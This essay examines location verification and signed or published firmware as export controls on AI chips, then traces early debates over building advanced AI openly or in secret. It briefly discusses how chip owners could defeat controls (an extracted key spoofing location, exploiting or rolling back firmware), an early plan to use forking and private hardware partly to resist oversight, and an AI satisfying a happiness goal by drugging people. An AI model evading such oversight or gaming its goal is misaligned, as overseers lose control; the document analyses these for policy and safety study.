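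The American proposals the regulator referred to were public. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters, within six months of its enactment, to equip restricted AI chips with a way to verify their location, in order to detect smuggling. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that could help establish where customers' chips were. It planned to publish the source code of the part that runs on customers' machines. If Congress does not enact the Chip Security Act by early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

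A chip doesn't need a satellite receiver to show roughly where it is. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), proposed measuring how quickly it answers a trusted server. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key of its own and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after a time t puts an upper limit on the distance:

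distance ≤ c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a company in Singapore. If the chip answers a server there within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away. If smugglers had taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, however good their equipment. A slow reply is weaker evidence that the chip has moved, because an ordinary network fault can also cause one.

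This method follows Kerckhoffs's principle, so the designers can publish the procedure and its code. Someone who extracted the chip's key could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer in place of the missing chip, but reading the code alone would not make this possible.

Location checks also differ from a kill switch, because a chip can report its location without being able to shut itself down. With closed firmware, however, buyers have to take the manufacturer's word that the feature does nothing else, so those who distrust the manufacturer may see little difference.

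### Letting owners inspect a control but not change it

Opening the firmware would let a buyer check this, but it could also let the buyer remove the control. That is a serious problem if a government requires the control because it distrusts the owner, though it matters little if the control protects the owner. A smuggler who was free to study, change and run the firmware would delete any unwelcome limit.

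Digital signatures already let a manufacturer publish its firmware's source code without letting others run changed versions on its chips. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key before running the firmware. Reading the source code does not help anyone forge a signature.

Nvidia's chips already work much like this. On the processors that Nvidia calls Falcons, the hardware checks the signature of the most trusted code, which can access almost everything on the chip, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. On chips up to the Ampere generation, a trusted program stored with the chip runs after a reset and verifies other firmware before loading it onto the GSP and other small processors, according to the same documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. Nvidia could therefore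 publish the firmware's source code and keep these checks.

Publishing the firmware's source code would help only if builds were reproducible, apart from the signature, which only the holder of the private key can make. The chip would also have to report a signed checksum of the firmware it had loaded, a process called attestation. Nvidia's confidential computing already uses attestation to assure customers that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. With published source, customers could also find out what the approved firmware does.

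| Firmware arrangement | Who can read the control | Can the owner change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed and signed | The manufacturer | No |
| Shown to inspectors and signed | The manufacturer and the inspectors | No |
| Published and signed | Anyone | No |
| Published, with changes allowed but reported | Anyone | Yes, but an overseer can tell |
| Published without signatures | Anyone | Yes |

Published and signed firmware would suit a government that wants location checks and a buyer who wants to rule out a kill switch. Stallman would object to the signature requirement. His movement calls such locks "tivoization", after the TiVo video recorder, which ran free software but would not run versions that its owner had changed. The lock also supports his objection in a practical way, because if Nvidia stopped supporting a chip, its owner could find a vulnerability in the published firmware and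 write a fix but could not install it.

Allowing firmware changes but reporting them would avoid this. An owner could install repaired firmware, and the chip would accurately report that the manufacturer had not signed it. An overseer could then ask why, or a cloud customer could take its business elsewhere. This would work for a data centre that wants to stay on good terms with a regulator, but it would do little against smugglers, who don't mind failing a check once they have the chips.

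Signatures also fail if the signed code has a vulnerability, and here the attacker may be the chip's owner, who has unlimited time, physical access and a strong reason to look for one. Publishing the source code would make the search easier, although owners already have the compiled files because Nvidia distributes them with its driver. After the vulnerability is fixed, the old version still has a valid signature, so the chip must refuse versions older than a certain number to prevent the owner from reinstalling the faulty one.

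It would therefore make sense to keep the code that enforces a control very small. People can check a few thousand lines for faults much more thoroughly than the tens of megabytes of firmware that manage a modern graphics chip. Nvidia might also be more willing to publish a small part than the code that reveals how its chips work. The rest of the firmware would still need watching, since a hidden function there could disable the chip without touching the published part.

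None of these arrangements lets a buyer check the silicon, and whoever holds the signing key can replace good firmware with bad. A Chinese buyer might read every line of the current version and still fear that the American government would one day order Nvidia to sign a harmful one. A chip could guard against this by requiring a second signature for updates, from the buyer or from an inspector whom both countries accept. But the second signatory could then block an urgent repair.

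## The early plans to build advanced AI as open source

Around 2000, some people who expected a singularity wanted to build advanced AI in the open from the start, much as Torvalds had built Linux. This plan was much more open than Nvidia's later approach to its kernel driver, which the company opened late while keeping control of its development. They hoped volunteers would finish the work sooner, but they also had to consider who would control an AI that anyone could copy.

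### Yudkowsky's plan

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999, revised 2000) described how to get from existing software to a seed AI. He wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that weapons made with nanotechnology would soon be able to wipe out humanity. He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, so volunteers and companies around the world would have to do much of the work.

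They would start with Flare, a new programming language, and Aicore, a general framework for AI programs. Developers could add modules to Aicore for particular subjects, such as chess or cash-flow analysis. The seed AI, called Elisson, would come last and use what people had learned along the way. Yudkowsky expected early versions of Aicore to cover their costs by finding bugs and making business software cheaper to write.

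He wanted the core to be open source mainly because he had so few people. Volunteers could do much of the testing and debugging. He reasoned that each brilliant idea takes up more of the team's time in a closed project but attracts more programmers to an open one. Users would also have ideas of their own, a point he took from Raymond. And if the framework was free, companies would build products on it, as they had with Linux and the web. Their business would bring in more users, some of whom would improve the core.

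Yudkowsky considered founding a company instead, but expected investors to insist on a proprietary core. He would then have ten full-time developers rather than one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers, which he thought was probably a net loss.

Rough arithmetic shows when he would be right. If a full-time developer works 2,000 hours a year, ten work 20,000. An open project with one full-time developer and 1,000 volunteers would match that if each volunteer gave 18 hours a year. But if each volunteer needed two hours of help a year from the full-time developer, that would take up all of the developer's time. Volunteers therefore add a lot only if they can work with very little help from the core team.

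### Influence but not control

Yudkowsky accepted that the maintainers of an open-source project have a lot of influence but cannot control it. If they tried to force a decision on the other developers, for example by adding conditions to the licence, those developers could fork the project, meaning copy the code and continue without them. He hoped to keep the lead through better engineering. He also wanted Aicore and Flare to be so modular that the main project could absorb any useful feature a rival added.

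He also saw forking as protection against his own organisation, the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that was to run the work under the plan. His nightmare was that its board would lose its nerve when the seed AI was almost ready, or start meddling with the AI's design. If the code was open, the engineers could answer, "We'll pack up our code and leave."

To make this threat credible, he wanted contracts that let staff leave together without penalty. The Institute would publish its accounts and salaries, and departing staff could take its contact lists with them. He also proposed a licence condition he called "patentleft". Anyone who built on Aicore would have to let every open-source project, including any that had broken away from the Institute, use any patents that resulted.

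Yudkowsky admitted that the engineers would still find it hard to leave the Institute, because it would keep its reputation and they would need a new funder to pay for a supercomputer. But even if leaving had been easy, power would only have moved from the board to the engineers. He regarded the AI's goals as an engineering question, and did not want a board, a government or a vote to settle it. He expected to run the final version quietly on rented hardware. He also planned for the work to continue if governments banned it, so openness was partly a way to resist oversight in this plan.

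For ordinary software, forking is a fairly harmless check on maintainers because users can compare the two versions and choose. It is much less reassuring for a seed AI, because engineers could leave and fork the project whether the board had stopped it for a good reason or had panicked. Yudkowsky also expected a hard takeoff, so the people who stayed to fix a fault might never get to use their safer version.

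### Why the Institute dropped open source

The Singularity Institute started in July 2000 and abandoned this approach within months. In a note at the top of the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute did not currently intend to use open-source development. A private team would design the seed AI in three stages, and the AI industry he had wanted to create might be unnecessary. He attributed the changes largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which he now thought might take fewer resources. If it turned out to be harder, he wrote, the old plan would still be a valid fallback.

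The note was in place by April 25, 2001, when Yudkowsky last changed the page. People on the extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, already knew of the decision. On April 19 somebody forwarded to the list a Wired magazine article about Yudkowsky, *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), and several members responded by complaining about the project's slow progress.

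Adrian Tymes, a programmer on the list, had offered many months earlier to help write Flare. Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for the design notes, which never came. Tymes argued that, in practice, finishing any complex system requires publishing notes detailed enough for other people to build from. He thought people who keep a design in their heads can fool themselves into believing it is complete. As an example, he described his own calculation about a plasma engine. He noticed mistakes in it only after posting it to the list, though nobody had pointed them out.

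Yudkowsky answered that the Institute had one full-time person, who had other priorities, and that Flare needed a full-time manager before anyone could start. Tymes replied that he had been volunteering to be that manager. He predicted that Yudkowsky would keep working alone until he let others help. Samantha Atkins, another member, wrote that some would-be volunteers would not write significant code without an assurance that it would be open source. Brian Atkins, a director of the Institute, said that it would hand Flare to a full-time manager once there was a specification, and would consider a volunteer. The Institute planned to start programming the AI itself late that year, with or without Flare.

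Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation on July 12, 2001. A list member who signed as "Reason" had asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where programmers developed open-source software together. Yudkowsky replied that he used to plan that way but had learned from Raymond's writings that open source suits only certain kinds of project. He gave three reasons why general AI was not one of them:

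1. Open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix.
2. Volunteers are hard to attract without a running program that does something interesting, and a general AI might need an enormous amount of code before it did anything.
3. Open source suits programmers who are only loosely coordinated, while an AI would probably need a very close-knit team, especially at first.

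None of these reasons concerns danger. Raymond's essay gives good support to the first two. He writes that volunteers are good at testing and improving what already exists, but that a project can hardly begin in the open style. Yudkowsky had accepted the second reason even in his original plan, in which he intended to recruit volunteers only once they had something to run.

Other projects had the same difficulty. In February 1999, Pugh (1999) invited volunteers to join a mailing list called OpenAI, unrelated to the later company. They would build an AI named Brian that could feel pleasure and pain, and give it the combined knowledge of humanity. Pugh admitted that the project was still a dream.

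Reason disputed all three points the same day, arguing that any software project needs a clear design, whether or not it is open source, and that a half-finished tool or a framework is enough to attract programmers. In every project Reason had seen, at least 80% of the programming time went into filling in parts that somebody had already specified. Reason concluded that a small team could design the framework, publish it and let volunteers build the components. Yudkowsky doubted that a mind could be divided up that way. He expected the work to require continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team. If some parts could be separated, he replied, a part-time volunteer could write them within a closed-source project.

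The main disagreement was over whether people could build an AI in separate pieces. Yudkowsky had written in the plan that the whole open-source strategy depended on dividing the AI into a shared core and separate modules. Once he stopped believing that a seed AI would divide this way, he had little reason to want a thousand volunteers. He still thought the Institute might open-source its tools, and on July 23 it launched Flare as an open-source project.

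Yudkowsky's three reasons are arguments against open development. They don't explain why the AI's code had to be private, since a close-knit team can publish its code and refuse outside contributions, as SQLite's developers do. They also don't address Tymes's plasma-engine example, which suggests that publishing a design helps its author even if no reader contributes anything. Yudkowsky may have had another reason for keeping the code private, but he gave none in either of his July posts.

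### When danger became a reason for secrecy

Yudkowsky was already working on the dangers of AI by then. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length work in which he asked whether an AI at or above human level would help or harm people, and described design features meant to make it benevolent. He had circulated a draft in April and invited comments. The table of contents he posted with that draft has minus signs beside regulation and "relinquishment", or giving up the technology, and a plus sign beside "selective support".

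By April 2001, people were also debating an open-source seed AI on SL4, a mailing list for those already comfortable with the most extreme predictions about technology. A member of the extropians list recommended these discussions to others that month, but it is unclear from his message whether anyone in them considered publication dangerous.

In February 2002, Robert Bradbury, an extropian, warned that an amoral AI might escape and spread through closed-source software. He therefore urged people to choose open-source programs, even if they worked less well. Yudkowsky replied that open-source security was excellent against human attackers, but he was not sure it would make much difference against an AI. Both were discussing the software that such an AI might attack, and neither proposed hiding the code of the AI itself.

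An August 2003 post on the extropians list argued that whether to publicise the possibility of seed AI depended on what building one would take. If it needs a huge effort, somebody has to organise that effort, and a popular open-source project is one way to do so. If it needs only enough brains or luck, convincing the public that it is possible could lead to antiterrorist raids on AI developers. In that case, the author advised staying silent to protect the developers, unless one thought AI dangerous enough to justify the raids.

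The same distinction matters for publishing code. If building a seed AI takes a vast amount of work, volunteers are valuable, and a stranger who copies an early version can do little with it alone. But if a small team can build one in a few years, volunteers add much less, and a careless stranger might be able to finish the published code. So when Yudkowsky lowered his estimate of the resources needed, he weakened the case for openness and strengthened the case for secrecy, although in 2001 he mentioned only the first effect.

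Yudkowsky's comments on Eurisko show how much his view had changed by 2009. Eurisko, a program by the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat, improved its own rules of thumb. In the early 1980s it reportedly won a wargame championship and designed good circuits. Lenat never released the source code, despite requests. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI. He remarked that a thousand programmers would be playing with it if the source were available, and he wanted to match or exceed its abilities in open-source code.

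*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the discussion site Less Wrong, proposed almost exactly that. Yudkowsky, whom others in the thread addressed by name, now wrote, "I'm glad the source code isn't published". He argued that a safe AI has to change itself precisely, which requires an exact theory of intelligence, whereas Eurisko threw together whatever worked. He didn't think Eurisko was advanced enough to be dangerous, but he considered it a first step on a path that could end in disaster. In another comment, apparently also by Yudkowsky, the writer said he avoided pointing out dangerous approaches until somebody he could influence proposed one, because others might use the warning as instructions.

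One participant objected that secrecy makes it more likely that a rogue will outsmart mainstream researchers, who could respond better if they knew as much as he did. Others doubted that Eurisko had worked as Lenat described, since nobody had been able to check. Because of the secrecy, people were weighing the danger of a program without knowing whether it did what Lenat said.

The code was also less well hidden than it seemed. People later found the source code of AM, Lenat's earlier program, and possibly that of Eurisko, in public archives. No disaster followed, but this is weak evidence about the risk in 1999 or 2009, because AI researchers had moved on to other methods by the time the code was found.

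At some point between July 2001 and 2009, danger therefore became an explicit reason for Yudkowsky to want AI code kept private. A comment in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a Less Wrong discussion from 2009 or later, describes him as reluctant to release work that he thought could help people build general AI. The commenter said the Institute's "policies of secrecy" and trouble recruiting were major obstacles to producing more research. Samantha Atkins had warned in 2001 that the project would lose volunteers if it became closed source.

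### OpenCog

In 2008 the Institute helped to fund OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, so it had no uniform policy of secrecy. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, founded the project with code from his company Novamente. In 2001 he had asked Yudkowsky how Webmind, Goertzel's earlier company, could make its AI friendly. Yudkowsky wrote him a paper on it within about a week, but Webmind collapsed before anyone could try the ideas.

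Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about the risk. In 2010 Goertzel publicly rejected what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. He saw much less reason than Yudkowsky to keep a design from the public.

OpenCog gave outsiders the kind of framework that Reason had recommended, and some tried to use it. In April 2010, David Zhang told a group of Python programmers in Chicago that he had started an open-source project to develop human-level AI on top of OpenCog. A few days later, Subodhini (2010) asked for details in a reply, *An open source AI research project*.

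OpenCog did not lead to human-level AI, and the large advances of the following decade came from other methods. This fits Yudkowsky's warnings about projects that lack a well-understood design and an impressive program to show. Openness was not necessarily the problem, since Webmind, a commercial company with paid staff, had also failed. The design and funding probably mattered more than the licence.

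### Curtis and Kurzweil on lost time

In *Open Letter to Ray Kurzweil* (2010), Keith Curtis, a former Microsoft programmer, told the inventor who had done most to popularise the singularity that his predicted dates were "way off". Curtis believed that closed development had held the world back, and that people could have had all the benefits of the singularity years earlier if they had learned to work together sooner. His example was Wikipedia, which started in 2001 but, he said, needed only technology that existed in 1991.

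Curtis quoted the chapter on AI from his book, *After the Software Wars*. He compared AI research to 1,000 people splitting into groups of five to write 200 separate encyclopedias instead of writing one together. Computer vision had enough researchers, he argued, but they were spread across more than 200 codebases, plus countless proprietary ones, and none had enough contributors to make rapid progress. He believed 100 scientists working on shared code would be enough to produce driverless cars, without new hardware or additional programmers.

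The book applies similar reasoning to hardware drivers. Curtis wants manufacturers to release them as free software, so that Linux developers can maintain them along with the rest of the kernel. The studies of Linux faults give this some support, since the drivers inside the kernel improved a great deal during the 2000s.

Kurzweil replied on November 3, 2010. He agreed that open source was vital and expected it to coexist with proprietary software, but asked why people still paid for proprietary software if open source met all their needs. Curtis answered that starvation also persists, and nobody takes that as evidence in its favour. This is a fair reply to the claim that whatever survives must be useful, but it doesn't show that proprietary software is useless. Curtis also didn't estimate how much time had been lost because of it.

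A reader named Miley made a better objection. The contributors to Wikipedia pool knowledge that already exists, while AI researchers are trying to create something with very little precedent. Yudkowsky's first reason in 2001 was much the same. Curtis's own figures also count against him, because he listed the 200 codebases separately from the proprietary ones. Those researchers had apparently failed to combine their work even where no owner stopped them. Another reader complained that almost every category of software had more than 50 early-stage open-source projects that never got anywhere. A licence can permit people to cooperate, but it can't make them do it, and the right to fork makes it easier for them to split up. (Curtis himself called the shortage of contributors a social problem.)

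Computer vision did advance dramatically soon afterwards, and the way it advanced partly supports him. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto greatly improved on earlier results by training a neural network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that other researchers had shared. Later, many developers came to share open-source frameworks such as PyTorch, much as Curtis had hoped and Yudkowsky had planned for Aicore. But Curtis was wrong that hardware didn't matter. The Toronto team trained its network on two Nvidia graphics cards, using Nvidia's proprietary CUDA software. Companies now routinely use open-source frameworks to build proprietary AI products, so Kurzweil's prediction of coexistence has proved more accurate than Curtis's claim that proprietary software was simply inferior.

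Curtis's argument in this exchange is entirely about speed. He treats the singularity as a set of overdue benefits, and doesn't ask whether an advanced AI could do harm, or who could correct or stop it once its code was public. Readers didn't raise these questions in their comments either, although the letter appeared on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, whose motto is "Safeguarding Humanity". Hibbard and the futurist Jamais Cascio, by contrast, defended openness on grounds of safety.

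Faster development is safer only if there is some reason to hurry. Yudkowsky had one in 1999, because he expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity unless a friendly superintelligence came first. Tymes reasoned similarly in 2001. He estimated that if the Institute shared its designs quickly, it had at most a few percent chance of bringing about a friendly AI by 2010 instead of an unfriendly one after 2030. Curtis gave no such reason. If he was right that sharing code would bring advanced AI sooner, sharing would also leave less time to learn how to make that AI safe.

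## The argument that an open design would make advanced AI safer

The argument that openness would make AI safer was partly an answer to a proposal to stop some of the research altogether.

### Joy's call to stop and Cascio's answer

Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made that proposal in the Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent robots that he thought might be possible by 2030. Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, but Joy feared that knowledge alone, which people can copy freely, would be enough to cause mass destruction with the newer technologies. He didn't expect defences to work. A nanotechnological shield against runaway nanomachines, for example, might malfunction and attack living things.

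Joy therefore called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons. He wrote that these weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily.

Joy also wanted companies to be more open with inspectors, though not to publish their work. Companies would be doing most of the research, and forbidden work might look much like permitted work, so inspectors would need to see a great deal of proprietary information. Joy expected strong resistance and suggested new legal protection for the information companies had to reveal.

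Jamais Cascio debated Joy that April and later answered him in *Open the Future* (Cascio, 2004), arguing that attempts to restrict powerful technologies drive them into the hands of secretive agencies, political movements and corporations. He thought that no country would risk falling behind its rivals for the sake of a treaty, and that people who wanted to do harm would get the technology anyway. Society would then need as many people as possible who understood it and could help with defence. He drew a comparison with computer viruses. Publishing source code may help a few people write viruses, but it lets many more find and repair the flaws that viruses use.

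*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) gave a more specific reason to doubt that a ban would work. It argued that countries would compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities like a human's, once somebody demonstrated that it was close. Before then, nobody could tell which ordinary AI programs were steps towards it. A workshop of about a dozen experts had tried to devise tests for this but could not agree on any.

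The history of biological weapons gives both Joy and Cascio some support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against them and then secretly built a huge weapons programme, as Cascio would have predicted. But although the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, its biological attacks killed nobody; the people it killed in chemical attacks died from nerve gas. Goertzel and Pitt observed that terrorists generally make little use of the dangerous knowledge already available to them, because they rarely have the skills to turn it into working technology. A finished AI program might not require those skills, since anyone with a copy and a suitable computer could run it without understanding how it worked.

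The comparison with computer viruses has another weakness. People can recover from a virus attack by cleaning their computers and installing a patch, so defenders can succeed even if they fail to stop the first attack. Cascio accepted that the new technologies might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. With a danger on that scale, having many defenders would help only if they could act before the first disaster.

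### Builders as everyone's agents

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, made the most detailed early case for openness as a safety measure. He began by observing that modern societies depend on people who act for others, as politicians do for voters and executives do for shareholders. These agents may be tempted to serve themselves, and the people they represent can restrain them only by finding out what they are doing.

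Hibbard believed that whoever builds superhuman AI acts for all of humanity, whether they like it or not, and would face an intense temptation to use it for their own benefit. Under existing laws, he expected machines that did every job better than people to make their owners immensely rich and leave everyone else unemployed. He thought a small group might even use AI to rule over the rest. He concluded that the law should recognise the builders as humanity's agents, and that preventing corruption would then require transparency, including an open-source design.

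Most of this argument is persuasive, but its last step doesn't follow. People often supervise their agents without making everything public. Shareholders rely on auditors, for example, and British inspectors read Huawei code that the public never saw. Publication would add some protection because inspectors can fail, but it isn't the only form of transparency.

Hibbard and Goertzel helped start a petition for transparent AI. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, by Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, explained transparency as openness about both what AI is used for and how it works. In *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), a discussion on the petition's mailing list, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna agreed that both kinds of openness were very important but thought that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous. She worried about laypeople running faulty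 code and about bad actors getting code that lacked safeguards.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, cited Volkswagen's emissions software as a case of corruption that trade secrecy helped to hide. The software did something different from what the company said it did. Researchers exposed the cheating without the source code, by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, but by then Volkswagen had cheated for years. That would have been much harder if outsiders could have read the code and checked that the cars ran it.

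Publishing the code would not stop a company from privately running different code, or from giving the AI a selfish goal. Hibbard had foreseen such goals in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which attacked the Singularity Institute's approach. He expected corporations to build AIs that valued profit and governments to build AIs that valued military and political power. He wanted a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate both kinds of AI. In a later article, *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent*, he proposed denying internet access to any AI that communicates with the public unless it is totally transparent. Under either proposal, the government would have to act on what the public found out.

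Goertzel and Pitt made a related argument against trusting a secret group, even a well-meaning one. Its leaders might become corrupt, a member might defect, or outsiders might seize the work by force. They admitted that terrorists might copy an open project and build something terrible, and thought that nobody could rigorously weigh that risk against the risk of secrecy.

### Finding flaws and checking proofs

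Hibbard's second premise concerns mistakes by honest builders. Yudkowsky wanted an AI design with a proof that it would stay friendly to humans as it changed itself. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied in 2006 that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would remain friendly. Hibbard agreed with Legg, because any intention has to exist and operate in a physical machine.

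Hibbard argued that if no proof is possible, as many intelligent people as possible should search the design for flaws. If a proof is possible, people still have to check it, because proposed proofs often contain mistakes. They also have to check that the design meets the conditions the proof assumes.

This is a good argument for outside review, since it holds whether or not Yudkowsky was right. Experience with ordinary software also supports it, although many faults survived for years in public code. Computers can now check formal proofs, but people still have the harder job of deciding whether the theorem describes what they want. For example, a proof that an AI will always pursue human happiness does little to show that the AI is safe if it measures happiness badly.

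Hibbard's own work shows how this can happen. In 2001 he published a proposal for an AI that would value human happiness and recognise it from people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected in May 2003 that an AI could satisfy this value by drugging people, or by replacing them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The design would seem to work until the AI was powerful enough to do either. His message is quoted in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), a discussion on the SL4 mailing list.

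Hibbard answered the next day that an intelligent machine would learn what really makes people happy, such as family life, freedom and meaningful work. In a June 2006 email, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) disowned the part of his 2001 method in which the AI learned fixed values from examples. But he still rejected a similar criticism, that the AI would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He argued that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person.

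In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admitted that his idea contained a serious error, which he had repeated in 2004 and 2008. The AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face criticism was wrong, but the error he accepted is close to Yudkowsky's point about drugs.

Publication helped an outsider find a fault. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled Hibbard out because Hibbard had published his (Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*). The objection came about two years after the proposal, and Hibbard accepted a closely related objection nine years later. Meanwhile he had drafted a regulation that would have made human happiness, measured in this way, the only permitted starting value for powerful learning machines.

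This is only one case, and there was no urgency because nobody could build the machine. Still, curl's maintainers had a similar problem with AI-generated reports, since deciding whether a fault was real took longer than fixing it. Yudkowsky found the flaw from a short description in English, so a builder could publish a design for criticism and withhold the code that would let strangers run it. Some faults, though, would show up only in the code.

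### Cooperation and signals of good intentions

Hibbard's third premise was that an open design would make the politics of AI more cooperative. He thought it would reassure the public that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decisions.

Hibbard's evidence came from three open-source programs he had developed for displaying scientific data, starting with Vis5D in 1989. None of his fears about publishing Vis5D came true, and its users' generosity constantly surprised him. Discussion on his programs' mailing lists was occasionally foolish but never turned into a flame war. By contrast, the community around a proprietary system in his university department was full of mistrust and technical problems. He acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal, but said the experience had changed his general political attitudes.

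This is reasonable evidence that a developer's fears about publishing code can be exaggerated. It is weak evidence that openness made people behave well, because scientists who want to display data have little to fight about, and he described only one proprietary system. It tells us nothing about misuse of advanced AI, since nobody could have used Vis5D to seize power or cause a disaster.

Other open projects have been much less friendly. In 2018 Torvalds apologised for years of abusive emails to fellow Linux developers. The public debate about safe AI wasn't very cooperative either. Hibbard compared the Institute's attitude to that of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, and Yudkowsky wrote that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design.

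In online debates around 2010, some supporters of openness argued that publishing code shows good intentions, because builders who release code under a permissive licence give up something valuable and can't easily keep the results for themselves. One supporter considered private promises almost worthless by comparison. Supporters also expected that people who share would recognise one another and work together, and that a secretive builder would look selfish and get no help.

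Economists would call the published code a costly signal. For it to separate honest builders from selfish ones, the costs have to satisfy

cost to an honest builder < value of being trusted < cost to a selfish builder

Publishing code might be a reliable sign of good intentions when a small company's code is its only asset, but not when a company has a large lead in computers, data or staff. Such a company gives up very little by publishing, so it could gain trust this way even if it were selfish. Even where the signal works, it doesn't show whether the builder is competent, and some participants in these debates were more afraid of well-meaning people making mistakes than of villains. A cautious builder might also keep code private because it was dangerous.

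### Malicious and careless builders

Hibbard accepted that an open design might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AI. But he argued that benign and competent people should outcompete them, and that friendly AIs should then help stop hostile ones. He expected AI to appear first in a liberal democracy. He argued that democratic governments had far greater technological resources than any other institution and, with enough public support, would win the race with an open-source design.

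For this to work, the benign builders have to win even though their rivals can copy their code, so they need some other advantage. Careful testing also slows them down, and a careless rival can skip it. By 2016 Hibbard and his fellow petitioners were complaining that closed AI projects had much more money, computing power and staff than open ones.

Publication also increases the number of people who decide whether an AI is ready to run. Suppose 100 groups have the code, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous version safe. The chance that at least one of them runs it is

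1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If only one group has the code, the chance of a launch is 1%. Real groups would not act independently, and a single secret group might be reckless enough to make the chance much higher than 1%. But if one launch is enough to cause a disaster, the risk depends more on the most careless builder than on the average one.

In another article, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, Hibbard argued that algorithms alone are not a big advantage to bad actors, because their AI would also need data about the world and others could detect them gathering it. Detection would be a useful safeguard if the AI were a robot that had to explore its surroundings, but it is less useful for a model trained on text, because anyone can download large public collections without attracting attention.

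Hibbard rejected Joy's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons, though he accepted that humanity had arguably benefited from keeping the details of those weapons secret. He wrote that nuclear weapons are useful only for killing, and that leaders who used them would destroy productive capacity and lose their legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would lose no productive capacity and would gain power, and it could use AI to stop anyone else from developing the technology.

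This is a strong reason to distrust a small group with secret AI. It doesn't show that publication is safe, because safety depends on what the most dangerous recipient could do with the code. Hibbard also assumed that an elite with a superintelligent AI would not behave stupidly, which overlooks the accidents that worried Yudkowsky.

Controlling nuclear weapons depends heavily on restricting materials as well as on secrecy. Much of the physics is public, but uranium and plutonium are hard to get. In 2003, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation for AI. Hibbard suggested on May 29 similarly restricting hardware. The government could stop the open sale of powerful chips, or require chips to shut down if someone connected too many of them without an inspection certificate. He disliked a similar scheme for protecting copyright, but he thought advanced AI justified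 this one.

His draft applied to learning machines that could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, when a leading supercomputer managed 4 × 10¹³. That threshold would now cover a single Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022 that can reach roughly 10¹⁵ in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The general idea would still suit an open design, because the public could study the code while the government controlled the machines powerful enough to run it. The arrangement would fail if later improvements let people run the AI on ordinary computers.

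### How much time people would have

Hibbard's exchange with the Institute in May 2003 was mainly about regulation, but it depended on a question that also matters for openness, which is how much time people would have to respond. In his May 10 reply to Hibbard's critique, Yudkowsky wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and the problem is people doing it by accident. He rejected six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that there would be no seed AI and no hard takeoff, and that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. He wrote that he might treat disputes about an AI as ordinary politics if it couldn't improve itself rapidly.

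Hibbard answered the next day that he had never called safe AI easy and that society already expects officials to regulate nuclear power stations. He also argued that nobody had ever kept an important algorithm secret for long, so the essential ones would reach powerful organisations anyway.

Goertzel then identified takeoff speed as the main point of disagreement. In a soft takeoff, regulation and careful peer review could help, but neither safeguard would be available in a hard takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he didn't find very reassuring. In his reply of May 26, Hibbard predicted years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. He accepted that regulation would come too late if events moved too fast for the public and the government to act.

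Takeoff speed explains only part of the dispute. Yudkowsky and Hibbard also had a disagreement that probably didn't depend on it. Yudkowsky thought that Congress could not understand how little it knew, while Hibbard thought that contempt for ordinary people always led to misery once a movement gained power.

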